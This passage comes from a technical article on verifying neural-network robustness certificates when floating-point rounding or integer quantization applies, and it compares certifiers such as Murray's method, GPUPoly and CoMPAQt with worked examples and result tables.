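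A larger L would not help, because the rounded network is not a Lipschitz function. Murray therefore keeps the constant of the exact network and bounds the rounding error separately. Let E_centre be a limit on the difference between the computed and exact margins at x, and let E_ball be a limit on that difference anywhere in the ball. Then

m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E_ball

≥ m(x) − L × ε − E_ball

≥ m̂(x) − E_centre − L × ε − E_ball.

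The first line moves from the program to the exact network at x′. The second uses the Lipschitz constant to move from x′ to x, and the third returns to the program. The image is certified if, for every competing class,

m̂(x) − L × ε − (E_centre + E_ball) > 0.

To calculate the two error limits, Murray's method goes through the network layer by layer and tracks two numbers. One, r, is the greatest possible length of the layer's exact output. The other, D, is the greatest possible distance between that output and the one the program computes. At the input, r is ‖x‖ + ε for the ball and ‖x‖ for the centre. D starts at 0 because the network receives an array already in floating point.

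Take a layer with weight matrix W and constants b, in which each neuron adds n products and then applies ReLU. Write ‖W‖ for the most that W can lengthen a vector, and |W| for the same matrix with all its minus signs removed. If r and D describe the layer's input, the limits for its output are

new r = ‖W‖ × r + ‖b‖

new D = (‖W‖ + κ‖|W|‖) × D + κ‖|W|‖ × r + u‖b‖,

where u is the unit roundoff and κ = (1 + u)^(n+1) − 1, or roughly (n + 1) × u when that is small. These formulas leave out a tiny allowance for results very close to zero.

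The term with D carries forward the error from earlier layers, which the weights can enlarge. The other terms are new errors from this layer. They depend on |W| because positive and negative products may cancel in the sum while their rounding errors do not. ReLU adds no error because it either keeps a number or replaces it with zero.

The last layer needs a different formula because the certificate depends on the difference between two scores. If w_c and w_j are the rows of weights for the predicted class and a competitor, ‖w_c − w_j‖ replaces ‖W‖, and ‖|w_c| + |w_j|‖ replaces ‖|W|‖. The constants b_c and b_j contribute u × (|b_c| + |b_j|). The certifier also checks at every layer that no input in the ball can produce a value too large for the number format, because overflow invalidates the error formulas.

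### A worked example

An invented network has 255 inputs, two hidden layers of 255 neurons each and no constants. Both hidden layers have ‖W‖ = 1 and ‖|W|‖ = 4. For the two classes being compared, ‖w_c − w_j‖ = 1 and |w_c| + |w_j| has length 2. The Lipschitz constant L is therefore 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. The image has length 10 and the radius is 0.3.

In 32-bit arithmetic, κ is 256 × 2^-24, or about 0.000015. Since r starts at 10.3 and ‖W‖ is 1, r stays at 10.3. The first hidden layer gives D = κ × 4 × 10.3, or about 0.00063. The second passes this error on and adds the same amount, bringing D to about 0.00126. The last layer adds κ × 2 × 10.3, so E_ball is about 0.0016. The same steps starting from a length of 10 give E_centre.

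| | 32-bit arithmetic | 16-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| κ | 0.000015 | 0.133 |
| D after the first hidden layer | 0.00063 | 5.5 |
| D after the second hidden layer | 0.00126 | 13.9 |
| E_ball | 0.0016 | 20.3 |
| E_centre | 0.0015 | 19.7 |
| Computed margin needed for a certificate | 0.303 | 40.4 |

The ordinary check requires a margin above 0.3, so 32-bit rounding raises the requirement by only about 1%. In 16-bit arithmetic, no image of this length can pass. Its exact margin is at most 10, and rounding could raise the computed margin to at most 29.7, which is still below the requirement.

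The example also shows that the allowance for rounding hinders certification most when the image is long and the radius is small, because the allowance grows with the image's length while L × ε grows with the radius.

### Results on six networks

Murray tested the method on the three image networks that Tobler and colleagues had used, two more networks that recognize handwritten characters, and one that classifies particle-physics data. All six networks had fully connected layers and ran in 32-bit arithmetic. The table shows the share of test inputs that each version of the check certified, whether or not the network classified them correctly.

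| Data and ℓ2 radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | 32-bit rounding included | With measurements from a 64-bit run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Characters in 62 classes, 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Characters in 47 classes, 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |
| Particle physics, 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |

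The CIFAR-10 network's large loss comes from its inputs rather than its size, because the network for 62 character classes has the same hidden layers and lost only 1.16 points. For CIFAR-10, the input length is about 207 times the radius, compared with 35 times for the characters. The allowance for rounding averaged 1.09 times L × ε for CIFAR-10 and 0.08 times L × ε for the characters.

Most of the 2,722 certificates lost on CIFAR-10 were probably true. Murray's earlier search of 8-bit images found no false certificates for this network at the same radius. The check rejects these images because its worst-case error bounds are much larger than the errors that normally occur.

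Running the network a second time in 64-bit arithmetic recovers about half of the loss. The certifier measures the distance between the 32-bit and 64-bit outputs of the last hidden layer at the image itself. It then adds the much smaller worst-case error of the 64-bit run and uses the total as D to calculate E_centre. For CIFAR-10, this alone raises the certified share from 18.90% to 30.14%.

The certifier cannot measure every input in the ball, but the 64-bit run measures the length of each layer's output at the centre. This length is usually far less than the product of the ‖W‖ values suggests. Adding the most that a change of size ε could contribute gives a smaller but still valid r for the whole ball, which brings the share to 32.95%. Murray intends these measurements for testing before deployment, when the extra run matters less.

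Wider networks also lose more, because each neuron sums more products. In a series of particle-physics networks, the loss grew from 0.42 points with 128 neurons per layer to 5.93 points with 1,024. With the 64-bit measurements, the loss never exceeded 1.4 points.

The method takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop. Much of the time saved over Tobler and colleagues' certifier comes from the calculation of ‖W‖. Calculating it in exact fractions took tens of hours for the first CIFAR-10 layer alone. Murray's program does the main matrix multiplications in 64-bit arithmetic and adds a proven bound on their rounding error to the result, which takes 19.5 seconds for the whole CIFAR-10 network. For the three image networks, the values agree with the exact-fraction bounds to about ten digits.

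The check also refused every false certificate from Murray's earlier searches, including those for the networks with altered constants. In the altered MNIST network, each of the 128 neurons in the last hidden layer has a constant of one million, so ‖b‖ is about 11 million. This makes r so large that the allowance for rounding exceeds any normal margin, so the check certifies nothing at the standard radius. The user can't tell from the refusal whether the network is dangerous or merely hard to analyse.

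At 64 bits, the check lost no certificates by accounting for rounding. At 16 bits, it certified nothing on any network, and it did not analyse the CIFAR-10 network at all because n × u was 1.5 in that network's first layer. This is a serious limitation because, for 8-bit images, rounding is most likely to matter at 16 bits. Murray leaves accelerators that add 16-bit products in 32-bit arithmetic to future work, and notes that the necessary error analysis already exists.

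### Comparison with GPUPoly

Murray compared the certifier with GPUPoly on the five image networks. GPUPoly's 32-bit mode does all its analysis in 32-bit arithmetic, so its errors build up quickly. To separate these errors from the effect of covering the network's rounding, Murray also modified GPUPoly to analyse in 64-bit arithmetic but widen each product by the 32-bit rounding error. This version is unsound because it does not fully cover errors in the additions, and its results are better than a sound version could achieve.

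The table gives the share of test images that the network classified correctly and the tool certified.

| Data | GPUPoly, exact network | GPUPoly, own 32-bit mode | GPUPoly, modified | Murray, exact network | Murray, 32-bit with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09% | 90.46% | 96.73% | 95.40% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43% | 0.02% | 17.49% | 79.54% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26% | 0.02% | 3.00% | 35.95% | 27.52% |
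| Characters, 62 classes | 74.46% | 0.00% | 52.13% | 75.37% | 75.01% |
| Characters, 47 classes | 54.54% | 0.00% | 0.69% | 71.25% | 70.06% |

On CIFAR-10, GPUPoly certifies more images than Murray's method when both ignore rounding, because it analyzes individual neurons. Murray's method instead uses a Lipschitz constant, which summarizes the whole network in one number per pair of classes. To account for rounding, GPUPoly adds an allowance to every product in its analysis, and these allowances compound from layer to layer. Murray's method adds a single allowance to the final margin, and this allowance grows more slowly.

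The two tools proved different things. GPUPoly works with ℓ∞ distance, so Murray gave it the largest cube that fits inside the ℓ2 ball, a smaller region that is easier to verify. But all the networks were trained with a method that keeps the Lipschitz constant small, which suits Murray's certifier. GPUPoly might compare better on networks trained in other ways. GPUPoly also took longer, with the modified version needing 92 to 547 milliseconds per image on a data-centre GPU.

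### Is any verifier practically sound?

Szász and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no verifier that is sound when the order of operations can vary. Murray's method addresses much of this problem because the bound it uses for a rounded sum holds for every order of addition.

Their Order3 network, whose switch adds 512 ones, 2^24 and −2^24, provides a useful test. For 514 numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, the bound allows an error of about

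514 × 2^-24 × (2^24 + 2^24 + 512) ≈ 1,028.

This covers the 512 that can disappear, so, unlike the ten verifier configurations tested earlier, a check built on the bound should not certify the network on any machine. The bound also covers the switch that detects number formats, provided the user calculates the bound for the least precise format the network might run in.

The guarantee still depends on a model of the hardware. Murray assumes that the program rounds every multiplication and addition separately to the nearest number in a known format. Some fast convolution routines break this assumption. The Winograd routine, which produced the most false certificates in Jia and Rinard's attacks, rearranges the calculation so that it no longer sums the original products, so a bound on those sums does not apply. Murray also excludes operations fused by a library, hardware-specific routines and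 reduced-precision accelerators.

Even ordinary software can depart from the arithmetic a certificate assumes. Murray found that TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning framework, replaces extremely small 32-bit results with zero and offers no supported way to prevent this. The difference is around 10^-38 per operation, so a negligibly larger error allowance covers it. But a user still has to check the software's arithmetic before relying on the certificate, and Murray ran the test networks in NumPy for this reason.

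The method has so far been tried only on fully connected ReLU networks. Murray expects it to extend to convolutions that add their products in the usual way, and expects residual connections and activation functions that round to each need one more error term. Rounding during normalization would also need a term, because D starts at zero only once the network tensor exists.

Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but wrote the certifier separately in Python and did not formally verify it. The checked proof also assumes that the program adds numbers from left to right. The extension to other orders relies on a standard textbook result.

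The Szeged group behind the environment-triggered backdoors is developing its own verifiers that account for floating-point execution. In slides from February 2026, *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, Szász (2026) announced an algorithm that handles varying orders of addition and two verifiers that use it, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic. According to the slides, only this approach can bound the group's backdoors. The slides describe the work as in preparation for publication and give no certified rates or running times, so it is too early to compare these verifiers with Murray's.

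### Making execution reproducible

Operators can also narrow the gap between the verifier and the deployed program by making the program always compute in the same way. A verifier that adds in the same order can then use ordinary interval arithmetic, and bounds for one order can be much tighter than bounds for every order. A fixed environment also makes tests more informative, because a backdoor that depends on batch size or hardware can no longer stay inactive during testing and activate later.

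*TAO* (2025) describes several ways to reproduce floating-point results exactly. Some libraries provide operations that always give identical results, and some training systems record rounding decisions so that a different GPU can repeat the calculation. Both approaches slow the system down and take considerable engineering work. A tool called FPRev can instead find the order in which existing software and hardware add numbers, which would let a verifier copy it, but this helps only if the order stays the same from run to run.

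*TAO* proposes a system that accepts small differences between machines. It compares each operation's result with a reference and allows deviations up to a limit derived partly from floating-point theory and partly from measured errors. This check could detect a service that runs a different network or uses much less precise arithmetic than it promised. But it applies only to submitted inputs, while a certificate has to cover every input in the ball.

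A certificate proved for a network in exact arithmetic can fail for a floating-point program, even one that rounds the same way on every run, because consistent rounding can produce the same wrong answer each time. The verifier therefore still has to include the rounding in its bounds.

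## Does integer arithmetic close the gap?

Integer arithmetic closes part of the gap. A quantized network, which stores its weights and activations as small integers, can produce the same output on every machine, so a verifier can analyze the values the deployed program computes. But quantization changes a network far more than 32-bit rounding does. A certificate for the original network may be false for the quantized one, so the quantized network needs its own proof. Exact verification has so far worked only on small networks.

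### How a quantized network computes

Quantization replaces a number x with a whole number of steps,

x_q = round(x / s),

where s is the step size, and limits the result to the range that the format can hold. An 8-bit format has 256 values. With a step of 0.1 and a range from 0 to 255, 3.75 becomes 38 steps, or 3.8. The number 30 would need 300 steps, so it becomes 255 steps, or 25.5.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, illustrate the calculation with a tiny 4-bit network whose step is 1/15. One neuron multiplies an input by 0.9, subtracts 0.63 and replaces a negative result with zero. For an input of 0.7, the quantized version works as follows:

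1. It rounds the input, 10.5 steps, to 11. The stored weight is 14, rounded from 13.5.
2. It multiplies the two integers and gets 154. A larger neuron would add up many such products.
3. It converts the result back by dividing by 15 × 15 = 225, which gives 0.684, and subtracts 0.63 to get 0.054.
4. It rounds 0.054 to one step, or 0.067, and passes this to the next layer.

The original neuron outputs exactly 0. The network compares this output with a competing score of 0.01, so the original and quantized networks predict different classes.

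The result also depends on how the program rounds halves. If it rounds them to the nearest even number, 10.5 becomes 10, the neuron outputs 0 and the two networks agree.

### Why the order of addition stops mattering

An 8-bit network usually adds its products in a 32-bit integer. Signed 8-bit integers range from −128 to 127, so the product of two has magnitude at most 2^14. A signed 32-bit integer can hold values up to 2^31 − 1, so any sum of fewer than 2^17 (131,072) products fits, as does every partial sum. If the activations range from 0 to 255 instead, the limit is about 65,800 products. Each sum in ResNet-50's last layer has 2,048 products, well below either limit.

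Integer addition is exact as long as the result fits, so every order gives the same total. The batch size, the number of processor cores and the width of the vector instructions no longer affect the total. The order switches that Szász and colleagues built also stop working, because 512 + 2^24 − 2^24 is 512 in any order.

Floating-point hardware can also do exact integer arithmetic, within limits. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number up to 2^24, so the hardware can add 1,024 products of signed 8-bit integers without rounding.

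Jia and Rinard give a more general condition. Suppose that every activation is a multiple of s₀ and every weight a multiple of s₁. The exact sum is then a multiple of s₀ × s₁. Let E be a limit, however loose, on the error of any implementation that might run the network. If

s₀ × s₁ > 2E,

the computed sum is less than half a step from the exact one, and rounding it to the nearest multiple of s₀ × s₁ removes the error completely. With s₀ = 1/16 and s₁ = 1/64, for example, the combined step is about 0.001. If the exact sum is 2.5, one machine might compute 2.50001 and another 2.49998, but both would round to 2.5.

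### Where floating point can return

The sum must be rescaled to a small integer before the next layer, and many programs do this in floating point. In the scheme that Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen describe as popular, the weights, inputs and activations are integers, but the constants added to each sum are not.

A tiny rounding error can change an activation by a whole integer step. Suppose a program has to divide an exact sum of 287 by 82. Dividing in 32-bit floating point gives 3.5, which rounds to 4. Multiplying by a stored value of 1/82, which is often faster, gives 3.4999998, which rounds to 3. Results this close to a rounding boundary are rare, but the resulting error is far larger than an ordinary floating-point rounding error.

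A program can avoid the problem by rescaling with integers as well. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) do this in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* with steps that are powers of two. The program adds the products, shifts the sum right by a fixed number of bits, adds an integer constant and limits the result to the permitted range. The first layer can take the 8-bit pixels directly, without dividing them by 255.

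The verifier must still use the exact rounding rule. Giacobbe and colleagues describe the shift as rounding towards zero, which would turn −1.5 into −1, but the arithmetic shift they use rounds down to −2.

### Why the original certificate does not carry over

Rounding an activation to 8 bits can move it by about 0.2% of its range, whereas rounding to 32-bit floating point changes a number by at most a few parts in a hundred million. A margin much larger than the floating-point error may therefore still be smaller than the quantization error.

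Many of the resulting changes do not show up in accuracy figures. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) reduced the weights of CIFAR-10 classifiers to 6 bits. Accuracy fell by only 0.29 percentage points, but the predicted class changed for 5.3% of all inputs and for 24.5% of inputs close to a decision boundary.

Adding bits does not make a network steadily more robust. The number 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one binary digit after the point, to 1/4 with two and to 3/8 with three. If the class changes at 0.3, the two-digit version gives a different class from the other two. Giacobbe and colleagues built a small network in which this effect makes the two-digit version vulnerable to an attack that fails against the other two. For another input, only the two-digit version is robust.

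They then measured the effect on an MNIST classifier with 890 neurons, checking whether any change of at most one or two grey levels per pixel could cause an error. They used the verifier Reluplex for the original network and their own method for the quantized versions. The table covers the 244 test images for which every check finished. The original network classified 94.7% of them correctly.

| Bits | Accuracy | Original robust, quantized not | Quantized robust, original not | Median time per image, quantized network |
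|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 25.0% | 3.3% | 18 minutes |
| 7 | 91.8% | 6.6% | 1.6% | 1 h 29 min |
| 8 | 92.2% | 2.9% | 0.4% | 3 h 41 min |
| 9 | 94.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 5 h 34 min |
| 10 | 95.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 8 h 58 min |

At 8 bits, the original network's robustness was misleading about the quantized network for seven of the 244 images. The quantized network probably misclassified many of the seven without any attack, since its accuracy was lower than the original's by a similar amount. At both 9 and 10 bits, one image was robust only in the original network and one only in the quantized network. By contrast, Murray found no false certificates among about 22,500 images for ordinary networks in 32-bit floating point.

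Testing with attacks is also less reliable at low precision. A standard gradient attack found every vulnerable image at 10 bits but missed about a tenth of them at 7 bits.

### Verifying the integers directly

Giacobbe and colleagues translate the whole quantized network into a logical formula about bits and use a general-purpose solver to check whether any allowed input changes the network's answer. The method is sound and complete for the integer program that the formula describes.

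Verification became practical only after the researchers rearranged the sums. A program usually adds products one after another, but they wrote each sum as a balanced tree, repeatedly splitting it in half. Integer addition gives the same total either way, so the proof still applies to the deployed program. For the 6-bit network, this reduced the median time from 3 hours 25 minutes to 18 minutes. At 7 bits and above, the solver finished within the 16-hour limit only with the balanced version. Three other solvers failed even at 6 bits.

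The method scaled poorly to larger networks. For a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons, the solver proved 99% of the tested images robust at 6 bits, with a median time of 3 hours 39 minutes. At 7 bits, every attempt timed out.

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić sped up this approach by up to a thousandfold in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*. Their program first calculates the range of values each neuron can take. It can then substitute constants for neurons whose values never change, give each remaining number only as many bits as it needs, and remove duplicated logic from the formula.

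The same paper contains the PSPACE-hardness result mentioned earlier. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) say it is a widespread misunderstanding to conclude from this result that quantization itself makes verification much harder. The hardness proof relies on conditions about individual bits, and on numbers so long that writing them out would take exponentially more space than describing the problem. Alsmann and colleagues prove that when the precision is fixed, as in an 8-bit network, verification is NP-complete, just as it is in exact arithmetic.

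Integer networks are hard to verify in practice because of the shape of their activation function. An ordinary ReLU has two straight pieces, so a solver has to consider two cases per neuron. An 8-bit ReLU is a step function with 256 levels, and the linear methods that work well on ordinary networks handle it badly.

Bound propagation avoids the search, and it needs no outward rounding here because the verifier calculates the bounds of each sum in exact integers. The verifier then applies the program's own shift and range limit to both bounds, which is safe because neither operation reverses the order of two numbers. The bounds can still be too loose to certify anything, so *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (2022) trains quantized networks that such bounds can certify.

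Binarized networks are an extreme form of quantization in which weights and activations can only be −1 or 1. A neuron with five inputs and a threshold of zero outputs 1 if at least three inputs match their weights, and −1 otherwise. This condition is logical, so a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solver can check the whole network. Jia and Rinard point out that such verification is sound and complete. Henzinger and colleagues write that this method could handle networks of decent size, but that binarized networks are not very common in practice.

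### Bounding the difference between the two networks

A user who has a certificate for the original network can try to transfer it to the quantized network. Suppose the certificate guarantees a margin of at least m throughout the ball, and a second proof shows that quantization changes each score there by at most e. The predicted class's score can fall by at most e and a competitor's can rise by at most e, so the quantized network's margin is at least m − 2e. If m is greater than 2e, the certificate also holds for the quantized network.

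In Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's 4-bit example, quantization can lower the first class's score by at most 0.14 and raise the second's by at most 0.06 for any input. The quantized network therefore outputs the first class whenever the original network scores it more than 0.20 above the second.

In this arrangement, the original network is only a mathematical reference. The deployed system never runs it, so its floating-point errors don't matter. The certifier's rounding still matters, as does any floating-point rescaling in the quantized network.

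QEBVerif, a verifier published in 2023, bounds this kind of quantization error. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) addresses the same problem with zonotopes, the shapes that DeepZ uses. The approach's weakness is that a single limit has to cover the worst input in the region, so with few bits, 2e can exceed most margins even if the two networks nearly always agree.

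### Preserving the original network's answers

Other methods aim to keep every predicted class the same but allow the scores to differ. *CEG4N* (2022) searches for the smallest number of bits in each layer. It proposes a quantization and uses a verifier to check whether the quantized network is equivalent to the original. If the verifier finds an input on which the two disagree, the next proposal must classify that input correctly. *Towards Bit Level Dominance Preserving Quantization of Neural Classifiers* (2025) likewise looks for the lowest precision that preserves the predicted class.

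*Certifiably Quantisation-Robust training and inference of Neural Networks* (Dang, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) instead guarantees a minimum accuracy for a continuous family of quantizations. It reports useful guarantees on several networks for MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, and special training improved these guarantees significantly. However, an accuracy guarantee does not identify which individual answers stay the same after quantization.

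Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's system, CoMPAQt, keeps several versions of the network and selects between them for each input. Before deployment, it calculates a limit d for each class c, which is the largest margin with which the quantized network can predict c when the original network would predict another class. If the quantized network later predicts c with a margin above d, the original must also predict c, so the system returns that answer. Otherwise, it runs a version with more bits and, if needed, the original network.

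Calculating d exactly would require the solver to consider every step of every neuron's staircase. CoMPAQt instead encloses the staircase between two parallel lines, half a step above and half a step below the ordinary ReLU. It also bounds how far each quantized neuron can be from its original counterpart. These simplifications can only make d too large, so they may cause unnecessary fallbacks but not wrong answers. On an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, the calculation took 0.4 to 1.5 hours per class on 32 processor cores.

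The table shows the results for that network. The last column gives the average computation the whole system uses for multiplication, including fallbacks, as a share of what the original network uses.

| Bits in the first version tried | Test images on which it agrees with the original | Test images for which the limit proves agreement | Cost of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.66% | 13.95% | 37% |
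| 12 | 99.91% | 90.98% | 31% |
| 16 | 99.99% | 99.42% | 45% |

At 8 bits, the limit proves agreement for only one image in seven, although the two networks almost always agree. Starting with 12 bits takes less computation because the system rarely has to run a second version. However, the device must store all the versions, and these networks are far smaller than ResNet-50. The proof covers every possible input, not just those in a small ball around one image.

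Even rare disagreements can add up when a system makes many decisions in a row. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen simulated 10,000 encounters between aircraft, in which small networks selected a manoeuvre every second. With the 8-bit versions, the aircraft deviated from the original networks' path by an average of 72,104 feet (about 22 kilometres), and with the 16-bit versions by 4,669 feet. With CoMPAQt, the aircraft followed the original path every time, and multiplication took about a sixth of the computation.

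CoMPAQt does not itself prove robustness, but if the complete system gives the same answer as the original network for every input, every certificate for the original network also applies to the system. The user can then certify the original network with any sound verifier and needs no separate robustness proof for the integer arithmetic.

This argument depends on floating-point arithmetic in two places. CoMPAQt extends MIPVerify and uses the solver Gurobi, whose numerical errors have produced false certificates, so the limits CoMPAQt computes could be slightly too small. The final fallback also runs the original network in floating point, and only on inputs for which the quantized versions had small margins, where rounding is most likely to change the answer. On the MNIST network, these inputs make up about 0.6% of test images if the 16-bit version comes first.

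### Smoothing with integers

Randomized smoothing can certify much larger quantized networks, because its proof applies to any base classifier. *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks* (Lin et al., 2021) does this entirely in integer arithmetic, but its proof has the gap described earlier.

Voráček and Hein's rounded-noise repair is a safer way to reach the same goal. Its noisy images contain only whole grey levels, so an integer network can process them directly, and everything up to the vote count uses integers.

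This combination also makes the certificate portable, because an integer network with integer rescaling classifies each noisy copy identically on every device. A manufacturer could certify images on a server, and the result would also hold for the chip in the product. The product would still have to run the full vote on every image it receives, although quantization reduces the compute each run needs.
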